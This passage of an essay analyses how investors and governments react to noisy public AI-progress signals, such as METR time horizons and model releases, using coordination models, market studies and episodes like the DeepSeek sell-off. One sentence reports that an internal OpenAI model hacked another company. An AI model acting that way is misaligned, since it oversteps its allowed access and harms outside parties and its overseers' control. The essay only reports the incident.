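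### Fire alarms and the value of reacting together

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that the world has no signal that everyone could act on. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three students with no actors, nobody reported it.

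Smoke is usually better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are drills or faults. But an alarm creates common knowledge, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky thought that AI would produce plenty of evidence of danger but no shared signal like an alarm, and that experts would keep disagreeing about whether the danger was near until it was too late to prepare.

If he is right, a group may need people to follow a public signal more closely than its accuracy warrants. Woodford's measure illustrates the effect by counting mismatch as a loss to the group. On that measure, the headline raises the well-informed developers' welfare from −0.109 to −0.08. The best weight for them to put on it is 0.30, so they underreact at 0.20. With the same developers and evidence, the headline did harm when matching had no value to the group.

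Some people who work on AI safety reply that no evaluation result will ever serve as the alarm. They expect that when a benchmark reveals a dangerous new ability, safety researchers will raise concerns and the people with power will carry on as before. In their view, only an obvious jump in what AI can do, or an accident that frightens the public, would make those in power act. Meanwhile, the benchmark may give companies a clearer target to race towards and investors a reason to fund the next model. If this is correct, governments give test results too little attention to be misled by a wrong one, and neither the hoped-for alarm nor the feared overreaction is likely.

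The events of July 2026 give the reply some support. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared about a week after news that an internal OpenAI model had hacked another company, Hugging Face. Mowshowitz writes that the incident changed his view of how urgent intervention was. But the statement gives a different reason, that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The timing alone can't show which reason persuaded people to sign.

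The statement was also an unusual public signal, because it contained little new evidence about AI. Readers learned how many people at rival companies shared their worry, and that those people now knew this about one another. They were like the students in Yudkowsky's example, who look round the room and see that the others are coughing too. Mowshowitz says he became more hopeful partly because such a letter could attract so much support.

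The value of joint action depends on the action. Companies that all slow down for the same safety problem gain something that none could get alone. If they all buy chips because of the same chart, each may only be keeping up with the others. For investors who compete to sell first, the original assumption that matching others' actions is zero-sum looks about right.

### A handful of large companies

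Morris and Shin assumed a large crowd, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI. Small numbers do not by themselves remove the reason to overweight a public signal, since the laboratory experiments found overweighting in pairs. But they weaken the particular motive in the 2002 payoff, which rewards an actor for matching others better than the average actor does. If there are only two companies, each is exactly as far from the other as the other is from it, so neither can come out ahead. With n companies the effective coordination motive is

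r(1 − 2/n) / (1 − 2r/n)

The effective weight on matching the others is 0 for two companies and, when r is 3/4, 0.6 for four. Four companies with a β of 16 would give the headline a weight of 0.14, and it would do them almost no harm (welfare would be −0.065 with the headline and −0.0625 without it). A company that gains directly from compatibility with the others, and does not care whether they gain too, would still have the full motive to match them.

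Large companies depart from the model more seriously because they can change the fundamental, here the actual pace of AI progress, which the model assumes people's actions do not affect. A developer that doubles its research budget because a chart shows AI speeding up may well make AI speed up, and the chart will then look more accurate than it was. A reassuring chart that shows slower progress could similarly help to slow it. In both cases, comparing the headline with what happened later would understate its original error.

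AI companies also produce many of the headlines. A company that knows how strongly others will react to its announcement has a reason to choose the timing and wording with that reaction in mind. The model leaves this out, because in it the public signal differs from the truth only by random error.

### When the headline is reassuring

In this model, a headline that understates progress distorts preparation as much as one that overstates it by the same amount. Suppose AI is progressing twice as fast as before but the headline shows no speed-up, an error of −1. The governments in the example then prepare, on average, for a pace of 1.2, and the developers for 1.8. If the headline had instead shown a threefold pace, an error of +1, the averages would have been 2.8 and 2.2.

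When the headline errs on the reassuring side, fewer governments also prepare enough. Without the headline, half the governments would prepare at least as fully as the true pace required, because half of their private signals would err on the high side. If they weighted the headline only by its accuracy, 16% would. At the equilibrium weight of 0.8, virtually none would. The loss of these governments matters a great deal if one well-prepared government could warn or help the others, and much less if preparation works only when all of them prepare.

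A company's reports about itself are a plausible real case. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a negative one. METR also thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it. Both lapses probably made the situation look safer than the evidence warranted. Someone who read only the published conclusion would have had no reason to adjust for them.

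In the model, being late is as bad as being early. For AI, being late may be worse, because a government can cancel an unnecessary precaution more easily than it can undo a disaster. Suppose that preparing too little does four times as much harm as preparing too much by the same amount. If governments could agree on a rule, they should all aim above their best estimate by about 0.55 times their typical error. In the model's units, this margin is 0.45 with the headline and 0.55 without it, because governments know less without the headline and their typical error is larger.

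Even when acting late is worse than acting early, governments that choose the best margin still have an expected loss 0.68 times as large with the headline as without it. This result depends on their adding that margin. A government that expects the others to add nothing will add less than it would on its own, because it also wants to match them. The wish to act together can therefore keep all of them late, even when each knows that lateness is the worse mistake.

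## How markets and governments have responded to AI headlines

Experimenters could compare the weight players gave a hint with the weight it deserved, but nobody knows the correct weight for an AI headline. Researchers therefore have to look for indirect signs of overreaction in what investors and governments do.

### Signs of overweighting

The most familiar sign of overreaction is a later reversal. If prices moved too far, they should on average move back as the truth emerges. A single reversal is weak evidence of overreaction, because any signal is sometimes wrong. If a wedding forecast is too warm, even guests who care only about judging the weather accurately will later have to correct their estimates. Even repeated reversals wouldn't show that people were trying to match each other, because people who simply read too much into weak evidence would also have to correct themselves.

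The proper size of a reaction depends on what is at stake as well as on the precision of the signal, so a large reaction to an imprecise signal is not necessarily an overreaction. For example, a 17% fall in a chipmaker's share price would be about right if investors saw a one-in-three chance that its future profits would be half what they had expected.

Another sign of overreaction is that share prices move alike at firms with very different exposure to the news, as if investors were following the headline without considering what it meant for each firm. However, investors can rank firms correctly by exposure and still overreact to the news about each one. Similar price falls can also be justified if the firms share a risk, or can happen because investors who borrowed money have to sell whatever they own.

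Finally, people may fail to respond when somebody revises the number. The theory predicts this if the revision gets less publicity than the original. In the earlier example, the forecast was 20 degrees, the cousins said 10, and guests with an r of 3/4 dressed for 18. If the couple now phone each guest to tell her that the evening will certainly be 10 degrees, but each guest thinks that nobody else got a call, she still expects the others to dress for 18, so she dresses for 16. That is six degrees too warm, even though every guest knows that the forecast was wrong. But a failure to respond can also have a simpler cause, such as a data centre that is already half built.

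### Bond yields around model releases

The broadest evidence comes from US government bonds. A bond's yield is the annual return from buying it now and holding it to maturity, so yields fall when bond prices rise. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) covers yields around major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version includes 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025.

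Long-term yields fell around these release dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks after the release. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some models. To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with as many dates per year as the actual releases. Over a window from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, few random sets produced changes as large (p = 0.039 after allowing for the many bonds tested). Over a window twice as long, the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.132). Yields showed no sign of reversing within six weeks, but the data are too noisy to rule out a reversal.

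Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17, which forecasters seemed to read as good news about the pace of progress. In the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more when the forecast date moved closer by a larger amount. This suggests that bond investors respond to what a release reveals about AI, not just to the publicity.

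The fall in interest rates is puzzling. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or fear that it will kill everyone, so either belief should raise rates. Using a simple model, Andrews and Farboodi calculated that, to explain the fall, the average release would have had to lower expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to about 1.5 and 2.9 points. They acknowledge that such figures may seem surprisingly large and discuss other explanations.

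AI could enrich people who own shares while the people whose saving sets bond prices expect to earn less. It could also give wealthy households more money than they want to spend, leading them to put some of it into safe bonds. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest instead that faster growth would make government debt safer, because tax revenue would rise much more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion and, if markets fully priced it in, cut yields by about 0.7 points. In the earlier sample of 17 releases they discuss, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days. By their arithmetic, investors would need to raise their forecast of annual growth by only about 0.013 points per release to explain that fall. But Andrews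 and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of insurance against a US government default, which should have fallen if investors thought the debt was safer.

Whether markets are overreacting depends on why yields fall. If they fall because investors expect less growth, the response is large and arguably in the wrong direction, but if they fall because government finances look slightly better, it could be about right.

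*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) also includes *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Its sample has 24 closed releases and 23 open ones. Over the 15 trading days before and after a typical release, long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points if the model was closed and rose by about as much if it was open. Across all releases, the change was close to zero.

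Open and closed models use similar technology, so investors who cared only about the pace of AI progress should not have responded to them in opposite ways. Investors may have been thinking about who would profit, or release dates may have coincided with other news. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference based on whether the Metaculus forecast moved closer or further away. His sample is different and mostly earlier, so his result does not refute Andrews and Farboodi's split, but it makes the split weaker evidence that investors were tracking the pace of progress.

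### Which shares moved

Share prices are a better test of whether investors distinguish between firms. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured a firm's exposure by how closely its share price had moved with growth in the use of AI models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models. The most exposed firms outperformed the least exposed by 1.7% over five days around releases by leading developers, or by 0.9% after adjustment for other known influences on share returns. The response to other releases was weaker.

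From January 2024 to April 2026, the most exposed firms outperformed by about 0.6% a week, and by 0.34% a week when Borri and colleagues excluded the weeks of major releases. If prices had overshot on release day, some of the gain should have reversed afterwards. But AI grew rapidly in this period, and a long rally looks the same whether investors are slowly learning the truth or getting carried away.

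A more specific test came in early 2026, when Anthropic promoted its AI agents as a way to modernise systems written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Many banks and insurers still run on COBOL and pay specialists to maintain it. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, compared two groups: eight companies, including IBM and Accenture, that sell services for old systems, and sixteen financial firms likely to depend on such systems. The table shows each group's average share return relative to seven large software companies, from the day before each event to the day after.

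| Event in 2026 | Sellers of services for old systems | Financial firms that use old systems |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January: Anthropic's announcement about service delivery | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| 24 February: market reaction to its COBOL news | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| 5 March: Anthropic's report on AI and jobs | 0.0% | −3.1% |

In February, investors marked down the most directly threatened companies more than twice as much as those companies' customers. A general panic about Anthropic does not easily explain that gap, or the change of order in March, when the news was about jobs instead of code.

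Investors were less good at telling which firms stood to gain and which stood to lose. Cheaper modernisation should help a bank with old code to replace, yet the financial firms' shares fell too. Investors may have expected the changeover to be costly, or some may have sold anything connected with COBOL. Gong scored each firm on how much its official filings discussed old systems, but the score did not clearly predict the fall in its share price.

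Almost all of the February fall came on 23 February, when the business channel CNBC covered the story. Over 24 and 25 February, the service companies lost only 0.9% and the financial firms gained 0.3%. A reaction to television coverage would fit a theory about public signals, but we cannot tell from Gong's dates whether investors learned something from the broadcast or expected other viewers to sell. Gong presents the results as exploratory because they cover only 31 firms, all responding to the same news.

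### The DeepSeek sell-off

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (fragments of words), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also said that training the underlying model cost about $5.6 million, compared with an outside estimate of $79 million for GPT-4. Investors concluded that AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed. Nvidia, the main supplier, lost 17% of its value, or roughly $590 billion.

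*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the market response to R1 with the response to Kimi K3, which another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released in July 2026. Like R1, K3 was close to the best models of its time, but it was not especially cheap.

| Change in price | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index of large US companies | −1.5% | −1.5% |
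| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI developer) | – | −35.1% |

The American market as a whole fell by the same amount after both releases, but different companies lost value. After R1, the chip supplier fell, while companies that could use cheaper AI, such as Meta and Alibaba, gained. After K3, the losses were mainly among smaller Chinese developers with similar products. This suggests that investors thought about what each release meant, although Taboga warns that other news, including renewed fighting between the United States and Iran in July 2026, makes it impossible to isolate the effect of either model.

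Demand for chips did not fall after R1. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Weekly use of AI models on OpenRouter grew about a hundredfold between January 2025 and July 2026, as lower prices led people to use more AI. This doesn't show that investors were foolish to fear a fall in demand. If they had seen a one-in-three chance of one, they would have been right to sell, even though demand would hold up two times in three.

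A better reason for suspicion is that the $5.6 million figure was an imprecise measure of the cost of developing the model, because it left out earlier research and experiments. Taboga notes that the efficiency claims came mostly from DeepSeek itself and that later analyses raised doubts about them. DeepSeek's low price was easier to verify, since anyone could buy access, but it didn't prove that the company's costs were low.

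*Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) reports that specialists noticed R1 at once, but public attention peaked a week later, when DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's American store. Share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January. Investors may have waited to sell until they knew that everyone else had heard, as Morris and Shin's theory would suggest. But they also learned more during that week from outside analyses and the first usage figures, so even an investor who cared only about accuracy had reason to act later.

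Famous sell-offs are a biased sample of how markets react to AI releases, because people tend to forget the releases that didn't move prices. Across the 30 releases in Andrews and Farboodi's study, Nvidia's share price mostly behaved as it did around random dates.

### The panic over Claude Mythos

In 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart with a time horizon of about sixteen hours at 50% success. Alarmed posts spread on social media, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the chart by solving nearly every task METR could give it.

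The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, objected to this reaction in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He pointed out that succeeding half the time is a low standard for work that has to be reliable, and that all the tasks involved software. He argued that much of the recent progress came from tools built around the models, such as programs that run and check code, which may help less where answers are hard to check. He also compared people who extend the curve indefinitely to someone who sees a baby double its weight in four months and expects it to keep doubling until college.

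The headline depends heavily on the success rate required. If METR's curve had a slope, k, of 0.6, as in the earlier example, a model with a sixteen-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about three hours at 80% and half an hour at 95%. The headline "AI can do half an hour of a programmer's work reliably" would have caused less alarm, although it describes the same results.

But a stricter standard changes the level of the curve more than its growth rate. If k stays the same, the horizon at 95% success doubles as often as the horizon at 50%. Marcus himself noted that METR's chart for 80% success has the same general shape. His objection therefore weakens the conclusion that Mythos could replace programmers much more than the conclusion that progress was fast. In November, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks, so growth had not stopped.

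Marcus's point about software weakens the case for alarm more, because it concerns what people can learn about θ from the chart at all. If Wildeford's worry is correct, people should also have reacted less to the exact number, since a test is an imprecise signal when a model can already do nearly all of its tasks.

It is unclear how much this panic mattered. Overreaction in Morris and Shin's sense concerns people's actions rather than their tone, and people who post in alarm may change nothing else they do. But the posts gave the chart an audience that included companies and officials, who could see how many others were paying attention to it.

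### The cryptography scare

Bitcoin is a more extreme case, because it earns no profits. Its value to most holders depends on what other people will pay for it, so their coordination motive is probably close to 1. It also relies on cryptography to prove ownership, so a discovery that weakened that cryptography could let thieves take coins.

On Monday 30 November 2026, a rumour spread that unreleased research from Anthropic had broken RSA, a method that protects much of online banking. Parekh (2026), in *The ‘AI Fear Arbitrage’, and Who Profits from the Panic*, describes how the rumour reached local television news and people online urged others to fill water jugs and print their documents. The research appeared that evening and was about future quantum computers.

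Later that week, the US National Security Agency urged a faster switch to newer methods and referred to recent discoveries affecting some systems in use. On Wednesday night Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume that the discoveries affected any system using RSA or elliptic curves, which Bitcoin uses. By Thursday morning Bitcoin had fallen from about $59,300 to $50,900 (Torpey, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*). Cryptocurrencies together lost about $200 billion in 24 hours.

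Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on Saturday 5 December, after most of Bitcoin's fall. They confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards. Bitcoin had dropped as low as $41,400 and then recovered to $44,600, according to 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), a Chinese report based on the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk. By 7 December it was at about $46,500, according to Tangermann's *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (2026). It had therefore regained a little over a quarter of what it lost after Prince's posts.

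The joint statement did not cause the crash and, if anything, helped to end it. The damaging signals were a vague official warning, an executive's advice to assume the worst, and a rumour, denied by OpenAI's researchers, that OpenAI had found a way for ordinary computers to match quantum computers at breaking codes. All three were very public and very imprecise, at least about Bitcoin. The joint statement was more authoritative but left investors to guess whether Bitcoin's cryptography was affected. By contrast, when Anthropic announced weaknesses that Claude had found in July 2026, it named both affected algorithms, so anyone could check whether a system used them.

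The partial recovery looks like overreaction, but Bitcoin had already been falling since September, and many traders had borrowed to buy it. Their lenders' automatic sales pushed the price down further. In one 24-hour period, exchanges closed $3.66 billion of leveraged positions across all cryptocurrencies. Forced selling can make a price overshoot even if no trader is trying to match what others do.

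It is also unclear what price would have been right. An analyst at Standard Chartered, a British bank, estimated that about two million bitcoins, roughly a tenth of the total, were in wallets whose public keys had been exposed. These coins would be at risk if a computer could work out the matching private keys. The bank cut its forecast for the end-of-year price from $100,000 to $60,000. The new forecast suggests that a large fall was reasonable, but the bank made it just after the price collapsed, so it may reflect the market's reaction instead of an independent judgment.

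Repeated alarms could also lead to complacency. Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, sees a familiar pattern of confusion around major AI breakthroughs. In this case, Monday's alarm was false, but Saturday's statement confirmed a real discovery, so people who had learned on Monday to ignore such stories would have been slow to respond.

### Headlines that made AI look slower

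A headline that suggests slow AI progress can make a government complacent and, on the same day, lead investors to sell AI shares. The complacency is harder to detect than the sell-off because there is no record of precautions the government didn't take.

The nearest thing to systematic evidence comes from the 13 releases around which forecasters pushed back their expected date for general AI. If investors had treated these as the opposite of good news, bond yields should have risen, but they did not. The gap between corporate and government bond yields widened, which suggests some worry about companies. Andrews and Farboodi also point out that these releases were not very reassuring. The forecast probability on another Metaculus question, whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the others.

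When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, many commentators found it disappointing and concluded that progress was slowing. In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks and raised its estimate of the model's time horizon by more than half. Anyone who had relied on the first impression would have needed to correct it, but a technical update is unlikely to reach everyone who heard the early criticism.

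Later in August, a report from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology became known for the claim that 95% of companies' trials of generative AI had failed. Its researchers had interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 managers. The 95% referred to organisations that had seen no measurable return, which is not the same as failure. The figure is also weak evidence about how quickly AI models are improving, since a company can fail to profit from a very capable tool. On 19 August, Nvidia's shares fell by about 3.5% and those of Palantir, a data-analysis company, by about 9%. Many commentators blamed the report, but OpenAI's chief executive had also just warned that investors were overexcited about AI.

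METR's study of software developers, published in July 2025, was much more careful. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks carried out by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. This result was valuable public information for readers who trusted programmers' impressions, because the programmers tended to make the same mistake. But the study covered only tools from early 2025, used on large projects that the programmers already knew well.

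In February 2026 METR reported newer data in which programmers from the original study seemed to take 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some programmers had declined to take part or had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The original result was out of date, though not mistaken. A company that still cited the 19% slowdown in 2026 would have been overweighting an old signal, and its rivals might have expected this because people remembered that figure.

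### Governments

Governments' reactions are harder to study than investors'. A market produces a new price every second, while a law may take years and have dozens of stated reasons. To attribute a policy to one indicator, a researcher would need to show that officials relied on the indicator and were not already planning the policy.

In the cryptography scare, public bodies both responded to alarm and caused it. Parekh notes that governments issued statements in response to Monday's rumour, which shows that officials can react to a single public signal within hours, though a statement is not a change of policy. The National Security Agency's later advice was based on actual discoveries, and that advice was the public signal that frightened investors.

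A warning from June 2026 is similarly hard to classify. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a joint statement by intelligence agencies that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The agencies urged company boards to make sure their defences would work in a real attack. They named no AI company, although people in the industry had been discussing Anthropic's latest models. The agencies could have been responding to those models, to secret evidence or to both.

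Laws with compute thresholds do give one indicator a direct effect, but lawmakers set those thresholds in advance, so crossing one triggers an existing rule rather than a new policy. None of the episodes described here shows a government changing a law or a budget because of one benchmark score, compute figure or company announcement. But the episodes are too few, and too concentrated on events that moved markets, to rule this out.

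## Whether to withhold, limit or qualify a noisy public signal

A publisher who fears that people will overreact to a noisy signal can keep it secret, show it to fewer people, make it vaguer, release it less often or attach warnings to it. The poor wedding forecast is a useful test for most of these remedies. With r at 3/4, α at 1/8 and cousins who typically miss by one degree, the guests' average squared miss was 1 without the forecast and 1.33 with it.

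### Keeping the signal secret and acting on it

The all-or-nothing rule of 2002 favours withholding the forecast, because its precision is below the hurdle of 1/2. James and Lawler made a much stronger case for withholding by assuming that the publisher can also act on what it knows.

Suppose the couple can hire heaters, and let θ now be the degrees of extra warmth each guest will need from heaters and clothes together. The couple's forecast is 10 and one guest's cousin predicts 6, and the two are equally precise. The couple keep the forecast secret and provide half that much heating, 5 degrees. The guests know the heating will be half the forecast, but they don't know the forecast. This guest expects the forecast to be 6, like her cousin's, so she expects 3 degrees of heating and dresses for the other 3. She ends up with 8 degrees of warmth, which is the best estimate of θ from both sources.

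The guest's wish to match the others does no harm, because she has no public signal to lean towards. But the couple must deliberately under-react to the forecast. If they provided heating for all the cold it predicted, every guest would expect the heaters to be enough, and what the cousins knew would go unused. The couple should act on a share of the forecast equal to the accuracy-only weight, α/(α + β).

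If the couple announce the forecast, the guests can work out how much heating there will be and dress for it, so the heaters make no difference. James and Lawler's formulas then give an average squared miss of 0.68, compared with 0.5 if the couple say nothing. The difference arises because the guests give the forecast too much weight, so publishing it does harm unless it is perfect. James and Lawler reached the same conclusion with a payoff under which people give public news too little weight.

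The argument fails if guests see the heaters before they dress, since they could then deduce the forecast. It also requires guests to trust the couple to follow the rule. James and Lawler add that they assumed no other public information, no cost of acting and only one policy goal.

METR and ARC Prize have no equivalent of the heaters, so the result does not apply to them. A government comes closer to having one, because it could quietly strengthen its computer defences after a worrying test. But it could not hide a new law or export control, and AI companies would keep publishing their own scores. If a testing body that usually publishes its results stopped, people might also take that as bad news.

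### Telling only some people

Cornand and Heinemann (2008), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, argued that an authority should always release its most precise information, but sometimes only to part of its audience. Suppose that a share P of the guests receive the forecast and give it a weight of w. The average action is then Pwy + (1 − Pw)θ, so a recipient's best reply is

a = rPwy + (1 − rPw)E(θ)

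The forecast still helps her to predict the others, but only those who have seen it. Solving for w as before gives

w = α / (α + β(1 − rP))

which is the original formula with r multiplied by P. On the 2002 measure of welfare, the best share to inform is (α + β)/(3rβ), or everyone if this exceeds 1. The table uses r = 3/4 and β = 1, so the average squared miss is 1 if nobody gets the forecast.

| Precision of the forecast (α) | Best share of guests to tell | Weight recipients give it | Average squared miss if everyone is told | Average squared miss if the best share is told |
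|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 50% | 0.17 | 1.33 | 0.96 |
| 1/4 | 56% | 0.30 | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 89% | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 5/4 | 100% | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

In this model, telling a limited audience is always better than silence, but the gain is small when the forecast is poor. If a leak would make the poorest forecast in the table fully public, silence is better once the risk of a leak exceeds one in nine. When the forecast is as good as the private evidence, which Svensson considered a conservative assumption, limiting the audience achieves almost nothing.

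An earlier version of the paper, Cornand and Heinemann (2006), argues that recipients would not want to tell everyone, since they would lose their advantage over the uninformed. News that spreads by word of mouth also creates less common knowledge than an official release, because nobody knows how many others have heard it. But journalists, who are not players in the game, have a strong reason to publish a confidential METR estimate.

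Unequal access is a further problem. Cornand and Heinemann concede in *Can central banks talk too much* that a central bank in a democracy cannot withhold the most important information from parts of the public. An evaluator that briefed only half of the AI companies would also give that half an advantage over the rest. Briefing governments that have little evidence of their own would make more sense, since in the earlier example they gained from the headline while well-informed developers lost.

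One of the milder methods Cornand and Heinemann list is to put information deep in a website, where a reader who finds it cannot assume that others have. An AI evaluator could leave its noisiest estimates in a technical appendix and promote only the more reliable ones. Everyone would have access to the noisy estimates, but a single popular post could still turn one into a headline.

### Sending different signals to different groups

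Morris and Shin (2007), in *Optimal communication*, describe a trade-off between how precise a message is and how far a group shares an understanding of it. Trabelsi (2010), in *Central bank communication*, applied a related model to people who also have private signals. The authority divides the population into n equal groups and gives each group its own signal, with an independent error. Only one person in n then shares any given error, so the weight on it falls to

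α / (α + β(1 − r/n))

If the couple had two independent forecasts, each with a precision of 1/8, and sent one to each half of the guests, each guest would give her forecast a weight of 0.17. The average squared miss would be 0.92, better than the 0.96 from telling only half the guests. But if the couple had to make the two forecasts by splitting the evidence behind one, each would have a precision of only 1/16, and the average squared miss would again be 0.96.

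If the guests share their forecasts, two independent forecasts become public evidence with a combined precision of 1/4, and the average squared miss rises to 1.25. AI indicators are public in the same way, since METR, Epoch AI and ARC Prize use different tests but anyone can read all of their results. Using different tests still helps, because independent errors partly cancel out, but it does not stop people from coordinating on the results.

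### Making the message less clear

Instead of a temperature, the couple could tell everyone that the evening will be "on the cool side" and let each guest interpret the phrase for herself. Her reading then includes a personal error as well as the forecast's shared one. If the personal error has a variance of v, her weight on the message is

α / (α + β(1 − r) + αβv)

A reader gives a blurred message less weight because it is less informative to her and because she is less sure how others have read it. Baeriswyl and Cornand (2012), in *Reducing overreaction to central banks' disclosures*, proved that blurring a message in this way can produce the same average weight and the same welfare as sending it to fewer people. In the wedding example, telling half the guests is equivalent to using words that each guest typically misreads by three degrees. This holds only if the guests' misreadings are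 independent. If everyone misreads the words in the same way, the forecast just becomes a worse public signal.

Baeriswyl and Cornand tested both methods on 126 people, mostly students in Strasbourg, who played in groups of seven with an r of 0.85. Each person played 15 rounds in which everyone saw the shared hint exactly, 15 in which only five of the seven saw it, and 15 in which everyone saw it with a personal error added. The private hints were always within 10 of the secret number. The shared hint, before any personal error was added, was also within 10 in twelve groups and within 15 in the other six. The table shows the average weight on the shared hint across all players, including those who didn't see it.

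| Who saw the shared hint | Equally precise hints: equilibrium | Observed | Poorer shared hint: equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, exactly | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Five of seven, exactly | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Everyone, blurred | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Both methods reduced the average weight, but apparently not for the reasons in the theory. When the hints were equally precise, players who received the exact hint gave it a weight of 0.67, almost the same as when everyone received it, even though two members of their group had not seen it. The average fell because the other two had only their private hints to follow. With the blurred hint, players most often chose the midpoint between their two hints, and they did so even more often when the equilibrium weight was below 0.5. They may have chosen the midpoint as a safe option instead of working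 out how others would read the blurred hint.

The experiment also shows that players did worse when they were excluded from the shared hint. In the groups with equally precise hints, players who saw it earned an average of 270 points a round, while those who did not see it lost an average of 75. Average earnings were lower with either remedy than with a fully public hint, but this does not count against the remedies under the 2002 measure, because the experiment's payoffs made matching valuable to the group as a whole.

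Baeriswyl and Cornand prefer blurring a signal to releasing it to fewer people, since blurring treats everyone alike and leaves nothing to leak. They acknowledge that a number is hard to blur, and suggest that a central bank could widen the range around its forecast. But everyone would see the same wider range, so this would not produce the independent misreadings the theory depends on. If METR exaggerated its uncertainty on purpose, it would also lose trust when somebody recalculated its results. Vague words can be even worse. In the cryptography scare, many Bitcoin holders seem to have responded to vague warnings by assuming the worst, rather than giving them little weight.

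### Publishing less often

Morris and Shin report that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly balance-of-trade figures because officials felt noise in the monthly numbers was making financial markets too volatile. Japan debated whether to publish preliminary figures for gross domestic product. Both cases involve a choice between early, noisy information and later, more accurate information.

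Suppose that θ stays the same for three months, that each monthly figure has a precision of 1/4 and an independent error, and that r is 3/4 and β is 1. If the publisher releases every figure as it arrives, the average squared miss is 1.25 in the first month, 1 in the second and 0.81 in the third, as the evidence accumulates. If it releases all three together in the third month, the averages are 1, 1 and 0.81. Waiting therefore helps only in the first month, when releasing the figure would raise the average from 1 to 1.25. If θ changes from month to month, waiting also leaves people without current information.

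Morris and Shin's British example is about accuracy more than timing. Commentators blamed flawed earnings data for unjustifiably tight credit in the spring and summer of 1998. But anyone who believed those data would have made the same mistake even if they had no wish to match others. Publishing the figures less often would not have corrected them.

METR could publish its time horizons in batches instead of model by model. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a three-month delay would leave the latest published horizon too low by a factor of almost 1.8. The delay matters less to someone who wants to know whether progress is speeding up, because one new model provides little evidence about that. The larger problem is that AI companies announce their own scores on release day, so their figures would be the only public signal until independent evaluators published theirs.

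### Attaching caveats

A caveat about a signal's imprecision lets people give the signal less weight. It conceals nothing, but it works only if people read it. METR staff said in MIT Technology Review in February 2026 that other people strip out such caveats.

A lost caveat also affects people who did read it. Suppose the forecast's true precision is 1/8, but most guests have seen only the headline number and think its precision is 1, so they give it a weight of 0.8. One careful guest has read the caveat and knows that accuracy alone justifies a weight of only 0.11. Because she also wants to match the others, her best choice is still a weight of 0.64. If everyone had read the caveat, and knew that everyone else had, she would give it 0.33.

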